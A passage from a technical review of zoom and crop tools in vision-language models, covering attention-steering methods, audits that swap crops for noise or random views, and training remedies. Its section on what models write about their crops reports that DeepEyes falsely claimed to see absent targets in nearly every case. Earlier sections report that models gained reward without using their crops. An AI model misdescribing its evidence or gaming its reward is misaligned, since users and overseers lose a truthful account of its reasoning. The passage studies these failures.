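where Aᵢ is the attention on token i and Sᵢ is its sensitivity. A token scores highly only if both are high. The software then finds the half-width, half-height window with the highest total score and gives the tokens inside it four times as much weight relative to the rest. This produces a map of where the model should look.

The software then adjusts the visual tokens slightly to move the model's attention towards this map. It repeats this six times, recalculating the map each time, and then reads the answer. The model's weights do not change, and it receives no additional image or tokens.

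Mao and colleagues' method, Thinking-Once, lets the model process the image and question up to an intermediate layer, where attention from the question's words is already fairly well directed. For each object named in the question, and for the question as a whole, it keeps the smallest set of visual tokens that together receive a chosen share of the attention. It averages the remaining tokens within each cell of a grid, which preserves a rough picture of the background. Only the kept tokens and these averages continue to the later layers.

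| Method and model | Image input | V* Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| InCue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 576 tokens | 61.3% → 64.4% |
| InCue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,024 tokens | 70.7% → 75.4% |
| InCue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16,384 tokens | 79.1% → 81.7% |
| InCue, InternVL3-8B | Up to 12 tiles | 70.7% → 77.5% |
| Thinking-Once, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | High resolution | 79.1% → 89.0% |
| Thinking-Once, Qwen3-VL-8B | High resolution | 82.7% → 85.3% |

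The InCue figures use one fixed group of settings for each model. Wu and colleagues report main results up to two points higher, but they chose the best settings for each test using that test's scores.

Both teams checked that the location of the tokens mattered. When Wu and colleagues steered attention towards the annotated target at 576 tokens, accuracy rose from about 61% to about 66%. When they scrambled the positions in the map, accuracy stayed at about 61%. Mao and colleagues kept only the tokens inside the target's box at a given layer and compared this with keeping the same number of random tokens. The target's tokens gave higher accuracy than the random ones at most layers, and sometimes higher accuracy than the full set.

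These results are good evidence that models leave some encoded detail unused, but the size of the effect is less certain. Thinking-Once gained almost ten points (19 questions) with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it averaged only 3.1 points across five models and made no difference to one of them. At high resolution, Wu and colleagues gained only about four points by steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the annotated target. Thinking-Once may do better because it also merges tokens that compete with the target, though the two procedures differ in other ways.

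Neither method replaces a good crop when the first view is coarse. At 576 tokens, even perfect steering gained only about five points, while the crop placed by the combined method gained 15. InCue also increased the average time per question from 6.2 to 52.5 seconds at the largest budget, even though it ran only on the third of questions where the model was least certain. Thinking-Once needs just one pass through the model and reduces peak memory use from about 20 to 16 gigabytes.

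Both papers acknowledge that their methods cannot restore what the encoder has lost. In one of InCue's failures, attention moved to a very small target but the model became barely more likely to choose the correct answer. Ge and colleagues found the same limit when they reused a region's existing tokens. With the coarsest views, reuse fixed only 4 to 19% of the errors that an oracle crop could fix, and it became competitive with enlargement only when the first view was close to full resolution.

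## Whether trained models use what their crops show

A model trained to zoom may answer correctly from the full image without using its crops. Helm and Gurevych attributed most of the gains from training models to zoom to better answering without zooming, but they compared final scores and did not track individual crops. Four studies from 2026 tampered with the crops or traced their effect question by question.

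### Noise in place of the crop

*Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* runs the simplest test. It lets a model choose its crop as usual, then replaces that crop with either random noise or an oracle crop. If a model relies on its crops, noise should lower its score considerably. An oracle crop should raise it, unless the model's own crops were already good.

They tested DeepEyes and CoF-sft, a model of similar size that learned to zoom only by imitating worked examples. The table shows their accuracy with two token budgets for the full image. The crops always came from the original image.

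| Model and token budget | V* Bench: own crop | Noise | Oracle crop | HR-Bench 8K: own crop | Noise | Oracle crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, 16,384 | 85.9% | 85.4% | 87.5% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| CoF-sft, 16,384 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| DeepEyes, 1,024 | 75.9% | 74.8% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| CoF-sft, 1,024 | 72.8% | 68.1% | 83.8% | 60.5% | 55.0% | 65.5% |

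At the larger budget, DeepEyes answered one fewer V* Bench question correctly when noise replaced its crops, and three more when oracle crops did. The researchers noticed that DeepEyes often chose an answer before cropping, then treated the crop as confirmation. CoF-sft relied more on its crops and answered 12 fewer questions correctly when noise replaced them.

The paper describes the changes at 1,024 tokens as insignificant too, but CoF-sft gained 11 points on V* Bench when given oracle crops. This gain shows that the crops contained useful evidence and that CoF-sft could use it. The model's main difficulty was placing a good crop. DeepEyes, given crops of the same targets, answered only three more questions correctly.

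The researchers blame how these models were trained. The full image had the same resolution as the image the crops came from, so a crop removed the surroundings without adding detail, and a model could earn its reward without using the crop. This is probably only a partial explanation, since Ge and colleagues found that enlarging pixels a model has already received often corrects its answer.

### Training on images too coarse to answer from

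The proposed remedy creates an information gap between the full image and the crop. Before training, software shrinks each image step by step, asking the model the question at each size, until the model's answer differs from its answer on the original image. The model then trains with this coarse version as its full image, while its crops still come from the original.

Suppose a model reads a shop sign as "bakery" when the photograph is 3,000 or 1,500 pixels wide, but as "library" when it is 750 pixels wide. Training would use the 750-pixel version, because the sign is still visible enough to find but the model needs a crop to read it.

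The reward is the same as for DeepEyes, including a zooming bonus given only for correct answers. But a larger crop includes more detail from the original image, so the model learned to make its crops too large. On V* Bench attribute questions, the average overlap between its crops and the targets was 25.7%, compared with 39.1% after ordinary training.

A second stage of training corrected this with 256 VisualProbe questions on which the researchers had drawn boxes by hand. Each question had several boxes, one inside another, such as the words on a sign and the whole sign. The added reward was

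r = ω × overlap + (1 − ω) × closeness,

where ω sets the balance between the two parts. Overlap counts only if the crop covers at least 90% of the smallest box. Closeness depends on the distance between the crop's corners and those of the nearest box, so a near miss still earns something. After this stage, the overlap on attribute questions was back up to 37.4%.

| Training, tested at 1,024 tokens | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
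|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.3% | 67.9% | 61.0% |
| With the information gap | 78.0% | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| With the information gap, then boxes | 80.6% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

The researchers repeated the replacement test to check that the model had come to rely more on its crops. Its scores with oracle crops and with noise differed by 11.0 points on V* Bench, compared with 3.2 after ordinary training, and by 18.5 points on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 4.5.

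### Splitting the gain into four parts

Noise tests examine a finished model, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, followed two models through training. Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not. Both trained on about 15,000 questions and were rewarded only for correct answers. At 21 points from the start of training to the end, each model was tested with and without the tool on V* Bench, both versions of HR-Bench and the three levels of VisualProbe.

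A model's improvement with the tool is the sum of two changes: its improvement without the tool, and the change in the gap between the two scores. Call this gap G. To see where it comes from, let F be the questions the model gets wrong without the tool and S the questions it gets right. Then

G = P(F) × P(crop | F) × P(right | crop, F)
 + P(F) × P(no crop | F) × P(right | no crop, F)
 − P(S) × P(crop | S) × P(wrong | crop, S)
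 − P(S) × P(no crop | S) × P(wrong | no crop, S).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(crop | F) is the probability that the model crops on a question it would otherwise get wrong. Ma and colleagues name the four terms call gain, schema gain, call harm and schema harm. The schema is the description of the tool in the prompt, and it can change an answer even when the model does not use the tool.

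The invented counts below show how the terms combine for 200 questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 120 | 140 |
| Call gain: wrong without the tool, right after a crop | 18 of 60 | 9 of 45 |
| Schema gain: wrong without the tool, right when offered it but not using it | 2 of 20 | 1 of 15 |
| Call harm: right without the tool, wrong after a crop | 7 of 70 | 2 of 70 |
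| Schema harm: right without the tool, wrong when offered it but not using it | 3 of 50 | 1 of 70 |
| Right with the tool | 130 | 147 |

Before training, the call gain is 80/200 × 60/80 × 18/60, or 9% of all questions. The two gains minus the two harms come to 10 of the 200 questions, so G is 5 points. After training, G is 3.5 points. Accuracy with the tool rises by 8.5 points, because accuracy without the tool rises by 10 points while G falls by 1.5.

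To summarise a whole training run, Ma and colleagues added up the absolute values of both changes at each test. Changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The rest was improvement without the tool.

During training, the tool became more helpful for Qwen2.5-VL. For Qwen3-VL, it became less helpful relative to direct answering, as in the invented example, so the 22% measures how much the tool's advantage shrank. It does not mean that better tool use produced 22% of the improvement.

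Before training, offering the zoom tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average score from 48.4% to 42.2% and raised Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 61.2%. After training with the tool, the two models scored 63.6% and 68.1% without it. The same training without the tool brought them to 64.4% and 67.8%. Training with the tool therefore made almost no difference to how well the models answered without it, whereas Helm and Gurevych had found a benefit of one or two points for Qwen2.5-VL.

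### Less harm, but little extra help

In both models, training steadily reduced the harm from having a tool. Qwen2.5-VL made fewer mistakes when it was offered the tool but did not use it, and for Qwen3-VL, cropping turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones. But call gain levelled off early for Qwen2.5-VL and declined throughout for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to keep the tool from hurting their accuracy but did not master its use.

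Call gain can fall without cropping getting worse, because as a model learns to answer more questions directly, fewer are left for a crop to correct, and those are harder. Ma and colleagues found that the share of questions a model answered correctly after a crop rose substantially during training among all those it had missed at the start, but barely changed among those it still could not answer without the tool.

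Neither check is conclusive. Using the questions missed at the start overstates the tool's benefit, because the model could later answer many of them without cropping. Using the remaining failures understates it, because these are by definition the questions that training did not fix.

The team also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool at both the start and the end of training, and still got wrong when offered it. The model had not cropped on 271 of them. Two researchers labelled a random 100 of these and judged that the model should have cropped on 82. They also labelled all 99 questions where it had cropped. The crop was in the wrong place in 52, showed enough for a person to answer in 37, and left the target too small or unclear in 10.

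If the sample is representative, the model's remaining errors came mostly from failing to zoom when it should have, which happened on about 222 of the 370 questions (60%). It misread an adequate crop on only 10%.

When a crop did correct an answer, it usually helped in the way a person would expect. Two doctoral students and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reviewed all 269 such cases from the end of training and agreed that this was true of 174 of 187 cases for Qwen3-VL (93%) and 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL (63%).

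A reward bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a crop did not solve the problem. It made Qwen2.5-VL zoom more often, which increased both call gain and call harm.

### Direct answering and random crops in six models

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues audited six models that can zoom. They first compared each model's performance with and without the zoom tool, prompting it to answer directly when it had no tool. They then let the model zoom but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the image. Each model could make up to 12 crops per run, and a run that used them all without answering counted as wrong.

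| Model | V* Bench, direct → zooming | VisualProbe, direct → zooming | V* Bench, random crops | Runs that hit the crop limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% → 83.3% | 42.9% → 42.9% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% → 84.8% | 29.7% → 37.3% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% → 83.2% | 43.7% → 46.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% → 86.4% | 38.9% → 45.7% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% → 91.1% | 36.9% → 48.6% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
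| Mini-o3 | 82.3% → 87.8% | 33.7% → 55.0% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Zooming did not improve DeepEyes's accuracy on V* Bench or VisualProbe. It raised Mini-o3's accuracy on VisualProbe by 21.3 points (this audit combines the benchmark's three difficulty levels). VisualProbe's crowded scenes suit Mini-o3's longer searches, but some of the gain comes from a weak starting point, because Mini-o3 answered fewer questions correctly without zooming than DeepEyes did. With zooming, Mini-o3 led DeepEyes by 12 points.

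Mini-o3's smaller gain on V* Bench is less certain. Its answers vary from run to run, and its average with zooming was 85.1% over four runs. If the direct score stayed the same, the gain would be about three points instead of 5.5.

Random crops made little difference to DeepEyes, which supports the result with noise. Thyme's score also barely changed, but this is weak evidence because Thyme made only about one crop for every ten V* Bench questions, so random crops could have affected few of its answers.

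Mini-o3's score fell by 64 points when it was given random crops, but this drop overstates how much its crops contribute to its accuracy, because most runs reached the limit without an answer. The model detected that the random crops did not show what it had requested and kept requesting more, so its average rose from 2.1 crops per question to 9.1.

To separate missing answers from other effects, the team repeated the test and told each model to answer when it reached the limit. Mini-o3's score rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, so missing answers explain 13 points of its 64-point drop. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, so missing answers explain 43 points of its 61-point drop.

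Wang and colleagues consider the remaining fall consistent with lost visual evidence, but allow that other reactions may contribute. For Mini-o3, those other reactions must account for most of the fall. The model had the full image throughout and could answer 82.3% of the questions from that alone, and real crops had added only 5.5 points. After a series of irrelevant crops, it did no better than random guessing, so the failed search itself must have disrupted its answers.

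The type of replacement also mattered. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when each crop was plain black, about twice its score with random crops, even though it could still run out of attempts. A black image is easier to recognise as a fault. In one run, when asked what a glove was made of, the model attributed the black crop to a technical problem and correctly answered "rubber" from the full image. DeepEyes received noise for the same question and wrote that the glove was "indeed" flexible, with a smooth texture, as if the crop had shown it.

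### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing every crop changes the whole course of a search. To measure one crop at a time, Wang and colleagues stopped the model at fixed points and read the probabilities it gave to the answer options. They defined

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option),

which runs from −1 to 1. They recorded g before the crop, after the real crop, and after a random crop of the same shape. Everything the model had written stayed the same in the two versions. The Visual Evidence Gain is

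VEG = (g after real crop − g before) − (g after random crop − g before).

Suppose g is 0.20 before the crop, 0.70 after the real crop and 0.35 after a random one. g rises by 0.50 after the real crop, but it would have risen by 0.15 whatever the crop showed. The Visual Evidence Gain is the remaining 0.35.

| V* Bench | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in g after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
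| Average change in g after a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Average VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Crops with almost no effect (VEG within 0.01 of zero) | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Crops requested when g was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| Average VEG for all other crops | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

DeepEyes moved much closer to the correct answer after cropping, but an irrelevant crop produced 87% of the same shift. The act of cropping seems to have helped it commit to an answer, whatever the crop contained.

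Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, made nearly two thirds of its crops when it already strongly favoured the right answer, so those crops could add almost nothing. When it favoured that answer less strongly, its crops helped a great deal. Mini-o3's crops became less useful as a search went on. Their average benefit fell from 0.104 for the first crop to 0.011 from the fourth onwards.

Wang and colleagues then sorted whole runs into groups. They call a run "calibrated" if the model started below the 0.95 mark, at least one crop had a VEG of 0.01 or more, and the model stopped in good time. Calibrated runs made up 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs and accounted for all of its gain from zooming on V* Bench. For Mini-o3, they made up 45% of runs and about 60% of the gain. The team calls the contrast between a real average gain and the many idle crops an illusion of visual tool use.

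This grouping partly guarantees the result. VEG is positive only when a crop moves the model towards the correct answer, so runs selected for a positive VEG tend to be the ones that zooming improved. Qwen3-VL-8B could also answer 84% of the questions directly, so zooming could have helped with only a minority of them. The idle crops waste time, but their number is not evidence against the gain.

### What a model writes about its crop

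Users may also rely on the crops as an explanation, checking where a model looked and what it reported there. This works only if the model accurately describes the crop, even when the crop shows the wrong area. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* tested this on V* Bench by replacing a model's first crop with a view of the target or a random view without it, then checking whether the model claimed to see the target in its next piece of reasoning.

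| Model | Denied seeing a target that was there | Claimed to see a target that was not there | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes reported the target as visible almost every time, so its reports gave no information about the crop. CodeV almost never reported it as visible. Its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region, but this had not taught it to recognise what the crop showed.

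When the researchers repeated DeepEyes's training, the share of wrong crops in which the model falsely claimed to see the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. Over the same period, its accuracy on V* Bench without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%.

They suggest that the training questions are the cause. As a model improves, it can answer more of them from the full image, and a reward for the final answer then gives it no reason to describe the crop accurately. Their own model, FaithTwI, trains only on questions where the correct crop still helps. A question q with image I and correct crop V qualifies if

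accuracy(I, V, q) − accuracy(I, q) ≥ δ,

where δ is a minimum improvement. If the current model answers correctly in three of eight attempts from the image alone and in seven of eight with the crop, the difference is 0.5. Later, the same model might succeed in seven of eight attempts without the crop, and the question would drop out.

The training set also contains images in which software has hidden the target, and the correct response to these is that the question cannot be answered. Other images have an unrelated area hidden and keep their original answer, so that the model does not learn to treat any editing as a sign that the question is unanswerable. An additional reward favours direct answers when the model can reliably answer without zooming.

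FaithTwI scored 90.1% on V* Bench and 56.8% on ZoomBench, up from 78.5% and 42.6% for its starting model. Its V* Bench score matches the one in the original DeepEyes paper, so accuracy alone does not show how differently the two models treat their crops. FaithTwI was less reliable with crops it had chosen itself, falsely reporting that the target was visible in 18.2% of those that missed it.

A model's written claims about a crop may not reflect what it uses. CodeV, for example, could say that a crop didn't show the target and still reach the right answer after further zooms. For DeepEyes, however, the written claims, the noise test and the Visual Evidence Gain all support the same conclusion.

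### Training zooming into a single pass

If most of the benefit comes from models answering better without crops, developers could train for that directly. Wei and colleagues call their version region-to-image distillation. Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Here, the larger models work from close-ups, and the smaller one learns to answer from the full image.

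Software first crops regions that each cover less than a tenth of an image. Large models write questions about these crops and answer each question several times, and the team keeps only the questions whose answers largely agree. Each question is then asked about the full image, where it may be ambiguous. For example, "the valve" is clear in a close-up of one hydrant but not in a street with three. The software therefore draws a box around the region and mentions the box in the question. The smaller model trains on 74,000 such questions by reinforcement learning and is tested without boxes.

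| Model | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 86.4% | 78.9% | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with its zoom tool | 90.1% | 82.3% | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| ZwZ-8B, distilled, single pass | 91.1% | 84.4% | 82.0% | 69.9% |

ZwZ-8B scored higher than Qwen3-VL-8B with its zoom tool and ran roughly ten times as fast. The comparison favours distillation, though, because only ZwZ-8B had extra training on questions from much larger models. A fairer test would train a zooming model on the same 74,000 questions.

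The crops and the boxes both contributed to the method's score. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 questions, the full method averaged 70.9% over six benchmarks. The average was 68.0% without the boxes, and 66.9% when the larger models wrote their questions from the full image instead of from crops.

*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined which benefits a model can absorb in this way, using several visual tools, including zooming, text readers and chart parsers. Its test shrinks an image as the model's software would, enlarges it again, and runs the tool on the result. If the tool's output still leads to the right answer, the evidence survived in the model's input and the tool only helped extract it. Otherwise, the tool had supplied information the model never received.

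They then trained one model with tools and another without. Among questions whose answers a tool's output had originally corrected, they measured the share that only the tool-trained model could later answer with its tools removed. Where the evidence had survived shrinking the image, this share peaked at about 19% and fell to 14% by the end of training. Where shrinking had destroyed the evidence, the share stayed at about 2%, roughly what chance variation would produce. The dividing line between the two groups was close to the size of one encoder patch. When they raised the resolution of the images in the second group, those questions became nearly as learnable as those in the first.

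Tool-to-Self tries to make this learning deliberate. The model starts with working tools, and the training software withholds them more and more often. When a tool is withheld, the model must write what it expects the tool to return and continue from that. The real tool still runs in the background, and the model earns a reward for matching its output. A further step moves the model's behaviour without the tool towards its behaviour when given the real output. Cui and colleagues leave out examples whose evidence is lost even at the highest resolution they can use. Inference without tools was 3.6 times faster than with them.

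### The case for zooming

The limit that Cui and colleagues found is the strongest argument for keeping the tool. Training cannot recover lettering lost when an 8K frame is shrunk to fit the token budget. A larger budget can preserve the lettering, but only up to what the model and its hardware can handle.

Zooming also helps when the input already contains the details but the model is unsure. Qwen3-VL-8B's crops had an average VEG of 0.55 in those cases. Zooming raised its score by 6.9 points on V* Bench and 11.7 on VisualProbe, without additional training by the auditors. The missed opportunities that Ma and colleagues labelled suggest that Qwen2.5-VL would have gained more by zooming when it needed to. DeepEyes had the worst results in these audits, but it is an early example from 2025, and not every model trained to zoom shares its failures.

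All of the models in these audits are open and have about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The largest closed systems may behave differently. Measuring Visual Evidence Gain requires the probabilities of the answer options, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI does not provide these for o3 and o4-mini, or a way to replace a crop during reasoning.

Researchers can get around part of this by supplying their own crop tool, as Chen and colleagues did for VisualNeedle. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on that benchmark with black crops than with no crops. At least one frontier model therefore depends heavily on what its crops show when a question concerns details too fine to make out in the full image. Closed models also have room to benefit from good crops. In Wei and colleagues' tests on ZoomBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 47.2% from full images and 70.1% from the relevant regions.

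## When cropping lowers accuracy

Cropping can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Ma and colleagues counted these losses as "call harm" in their training study, but they aren't visible in most published scores, because an average shows only the net change from answers gained and lost. The losses have several causes, which need different remedies.

### Four causes of error

Replacing the full image with a crop can remove a landmark that the question depends on. A close-up of a broom shows its colour, but not whether it stands to the left of a chair outside the frame. In the pilot for Retrieval-Augmented Perception, accuracy on cross-object questions fell when joined crops replaced the full image.

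Keeping the full image prevents that loss, but an added crop can still draw the model to a misleading detail. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked what is prohibited when driving on a street. From the full image, the model correctly answered "speeding". When the software added a crop of a sign reading "SLOW DOWN", the model answered "slow down", which the sign tells drivers to do.

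A crop can also leave out the context needed to place its contents in the scene. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counting question about marks in a grid. The crop made the marks legible but left out the row and column headers, so the model could read the marks but could not match them to their cells.

The edge of a crop may also cut through an object or a group that the model has to count. In one question from *ZoomGain*, a project discussed below, the model must count the burger pictures on part of a menu board. The answer is eight, but a crop that cut off two would show six, and nothing in the crop would indicate that any were missing.

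### Spatial questions in the crop-selection test

Cropping seems most likely to lower accuracy on spatial questions, since they depend on how objects relate across the image. Tiwari and colleagues compared ways of choosing a crop for Qwen3-VL-8B, and their preprint includes results for the 76 spatial questions in V* Bench.

| Crop added to the full image | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
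| None | 75.0% | 57 |
| Centre | 76.3% | 58 |
| Random | 70.5% | About 54 |
| Chosen for the most peaked answer | 80.3% | 61 |
| Chosen for the least peaked answer | 64.5% | 49 |
| Oracle | 72.4% | 55 |

The oracle crop, which had raised accuracy on attribute questions to 100%, scored below both the chosen crop and no crop. The model had the full image in every condition, so the global context was never missing from its input. Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless explain the lower score by saying that a tight crop destroys the context these questions require. They suggest that future work give the model the full image together with the crop, which their setup already did.

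The model may have relied too much on the crop and too little on the full image, which would make this a case of distraction. The preprint describes the oracle crop only as tight, so it may have shown one of the two objects or both. A close-up of one object does not show its position relative to the other.

The fall from 75.0% to 72.4% is also a difference of only two questions. Even if the oracle crop had no effect on accuracy, a gap of two or more would appear at least half the time among questions whose answers changed. The six-question gap between the chosen and oracle crops is somewhat stronger evidence, but some of that gap may come from choosing among 16 answers, as on attribute questions.

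The team offers the same explanation for a failed experiment that trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to match the answers it gave when it had a crop. In the worst version, spatial accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.8%, a difference of three questions. That version also got two fewer attribute questions right, so the damage was not clearly specific to spatial questions.

VisLens, the method that locates targets in one pass, produced the opposite result. When He and colleagues added a separate crop of each object to the full image, all three models they tested answered six or seven more of the same 76 spatial questions correctly. Scores on HR-Bench's cross-object questions also rose in every case, by 1.7 to 7.7 points. These gains were mostly smaller than those for one-object questions, but they show that adding close crops does not generally make spatial answers less accurate.

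### The full image beside the crop

A crop loses its position because the model encodes it as a separate image with its own coordinates. Suppose the top-left corner of a crop lies r₀ pixels down and c₀ pixels across in the original, and the software enlarges the crop by a factor s. A point that lies Δr down and Δc across from that corner is then at

(r₀ + Δr, c₀ + Δc) in the full image and (s × Δr, s × Δc) in the crop.

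If the crop starts 1,400 pixels down and 2,000 across and the software enlarges it by a factor of four, a mark 1,430 pixels down and 2,050 across in the full image appears 120 down and 200 across in the crop. To locate the mark in the scene, the model has to reverse this calculation or recognise the surroundings.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could match a cropped detail to its place in the whole scene. They used 50 images from BabyVision, a benchmark of basic visual puzzles, and enlarged a crop from each by up to four times. The model was right for 72% of the images at every enlargement when it was given the full image beside the crop, but for only 40 to 58% when it was given the crop alone at 1.5 times its original size or larger.

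That is 36 of 50 images, compared with 20 to 29. The smallest gap could be chance, but the largest is hard to attribute to chance. With isolated crops, the model's error in locating the target grew with the target's distance from the top-left corner of the full image. This also fits the explanation, since it would happen if the model partly treated positions in the crop as positions in the full image.

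Cropping may also lower accuracy by changing how the encoder represents the same part of an image. The researchers compared the model's representations of a small patch in the full image and in a crop one eighth as wide. The two were identical at the first stage of encoding, but their similarity fell to 0.39 by the end and to 0.31 once the model assigned positions.

*ResVision* addresses this by returning the full image with every crop. It compares this method with VISTA, an existing procedure in which the model can make up to four tool calls and receives each crop without the full image. The model has the full image at the start in both procedures, so the comparison measures the value of repeating it with each crop.

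They also tested a second remedy, resizing the full image before the model processes it. Software estimates how much fine detail the image contains and sets its size between 512 and 4,608 tokens, so a dense diagram gets more tokens than a smooth photograph. The table shows average accuracy over 29 benchmarks.

| Model | Crop alone → crop with full image | The same, with resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 76.6% → 78.6% | 78.3% → 79.0% |
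| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.0% → 75.1% | 76.0% → 76.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% → 75.1% | 75.3% → 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 70.1% → 71.6% | 70.9% → 72.0% |

Repeating the full image helped every model, by an average of 1.4 points without resizing and 0.8 points with resizing. These gains are much smaller than the gap in the matching test, probably because many questions in the 29 benchmarks do not depend on knowing exactly where a detail is.

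The team also ran V* Bench, which was not among the 29. The complete system with both remedies gained at most one point over VISTA for three of the models and 4.5 points for DeepSeek. Lost position does not seem to be a major problem for most current models on this kind of question.

Zhan and colleagues also had Kimi-K3 sort the errors in 20,148 answers from each system by type. When the full image was repeated, errors in which the model attached a detail to the wrong object or cell fell by 30%, hardly more than the 28% for errors of all types. Those errors should have fallen the most if repeating the image mainly helped models place details correctly.

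Errors in which the model read too much into a local detail fell by only 12.5%. In one of these, a close-up of a volleyball player's arms and the ball looked like a "set", while the player's whole pose showed a "bump". The full image contains the context needed to avoid such errors, so models evidently don't always use it. These error counts include the effect of resizing, and Kimi-K3 judged its own answers along with those of the other models.

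### Margins, joint crops and coordinates

The simplest way to keep some context is to leave a wider margin around the target. In VisLens, the default margin is one cell of the visual-token grid. When He and colleagues widened it to between two and four cells for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the V* Bench score fell from 74.3% to between 73.3% and 73.8%, a loss of one or two questions. The model also had the full image, however, and a method that discards it might need the wider margin more.

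When the researchers made the crops smaller by lowering the limit on each object's box from 20% of the image to 10%, the model's score fell to 68.6%, or 11 fewer correct answers. With limits of 30% and 40%, it scored about the same as with 20%. The researchers suggest that smaller crops can miss useful evidence around the target. The model still scored higher with the 10% limit than without any crop, when it reached 64.9%.

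When a question involves two objects, the software can crop each one separately or draw a single box around both. The single box shows how the objects are arranged, but the area between them also takes up tokens.

| Crops given with the full image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 62.1% | 56.5% |
| One for each object | 74.3% | 70.6% | 65.1% |
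| One joint crop | 75.9% | 71.0% | 62.0% |

The joint crop did slightly better on V* Bench and worse on HR-Bench 8K. He and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the distance between objects. Suppose two 40-pixel objects lie 4,000 pixels apart in an 8K frame, and the model receives each crop at a width of 1,000 pixels. A joint crop would shrink fourfold, leaving each object 10 pixels wide. Separate crops 250 pixels wide would enlarge each object to 160 pixels.

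However, the evidence for choosing between them is limited. Their scores differ by three questions on V* Bench and by the equivalent of about six of the 200 questions on HR-Bench 8K, and both results come from a single model. A system could make a joint crop only when the objects are close together.

LookWise also merges the boxes of several objects into one crop. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it scored 86.4% on V* Bench, five questions behind Zoom Eye's published 89.0%. Shen and colleagues blame LookWise's tight boxes, which they say can leave out the surroundings when objects are far apart. They report only overall scores for this comparison, which don't show whether the gap came from spatial questions.

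Stating the crop's coordinates in the prompt is another way to preserve its position. SEAL did this for every object it found, but its gain on spatial questions came from the search, the crops and the coordinates together, so it is impossible to tell how much the coordinates contributed.

Coordinates may not be enough. A model that requests a crop has to specify the region, so it already has information about the crop's position. In *ResVision*, repeating the full image still improved accuracy for models that had chosen their own crops this way, apparently because seeing the surroundings gave them information that the coordinates did not.

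### Groups that extend beyond the crop

A model can still miscount after it is shown the full image again if it relies on a crop that cuts off some of the objects. Researchers who write test questions from crops face a particular risk, because such a crop can put a wrong answer in the answer key. In ZoomBench, for example, one crop found during checking showed three tennis balls, while the full image showed four.

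*ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for this. The software writes questions about details that a model can describe from a close-up but not from the full image. It requires three models to agree on where the target is, then widens the box to include more of the surroundings. If the crop contains several objects of the same kind, the software marks the intended one with a red rectangle.

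A model then compares the crop with the full image and checks whether any relevant text or objects continue past the crop's edge. For text, it can narrow the question to a complete block inside the crop. It discards a counting question if any of the objects to be counted lie outside the crop, since rewording the answer would not make the crop reliable. Two models must also each be able to answer every remaining question from the crop in at least six of ten attempts.

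These rules make the answers more trustworthy, but they keep only questions that a good crop is enough to answer, so the benchmark cannot show how often a crop misleads. Scores on such benchmarks therefore favour cropping, especially for counting. Of the 94 counting questions that remain, 67 have an answer of three or less, so missing a single object would change the answer substantially.

The benchmark's 1,000 questions are still difficult to answer from the full image. The best of 28 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61.1%. The same process also produced useful training data. After training on 9,000 *ZoomGain* questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.2% on V* Bench, compared with 90.6% after training on as many of Wei and colleagues' questions about the same images. Shen and colleagues measured how much the choice of details and the wrong answer options contributed to such gains, but not the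 effect of the edge check.

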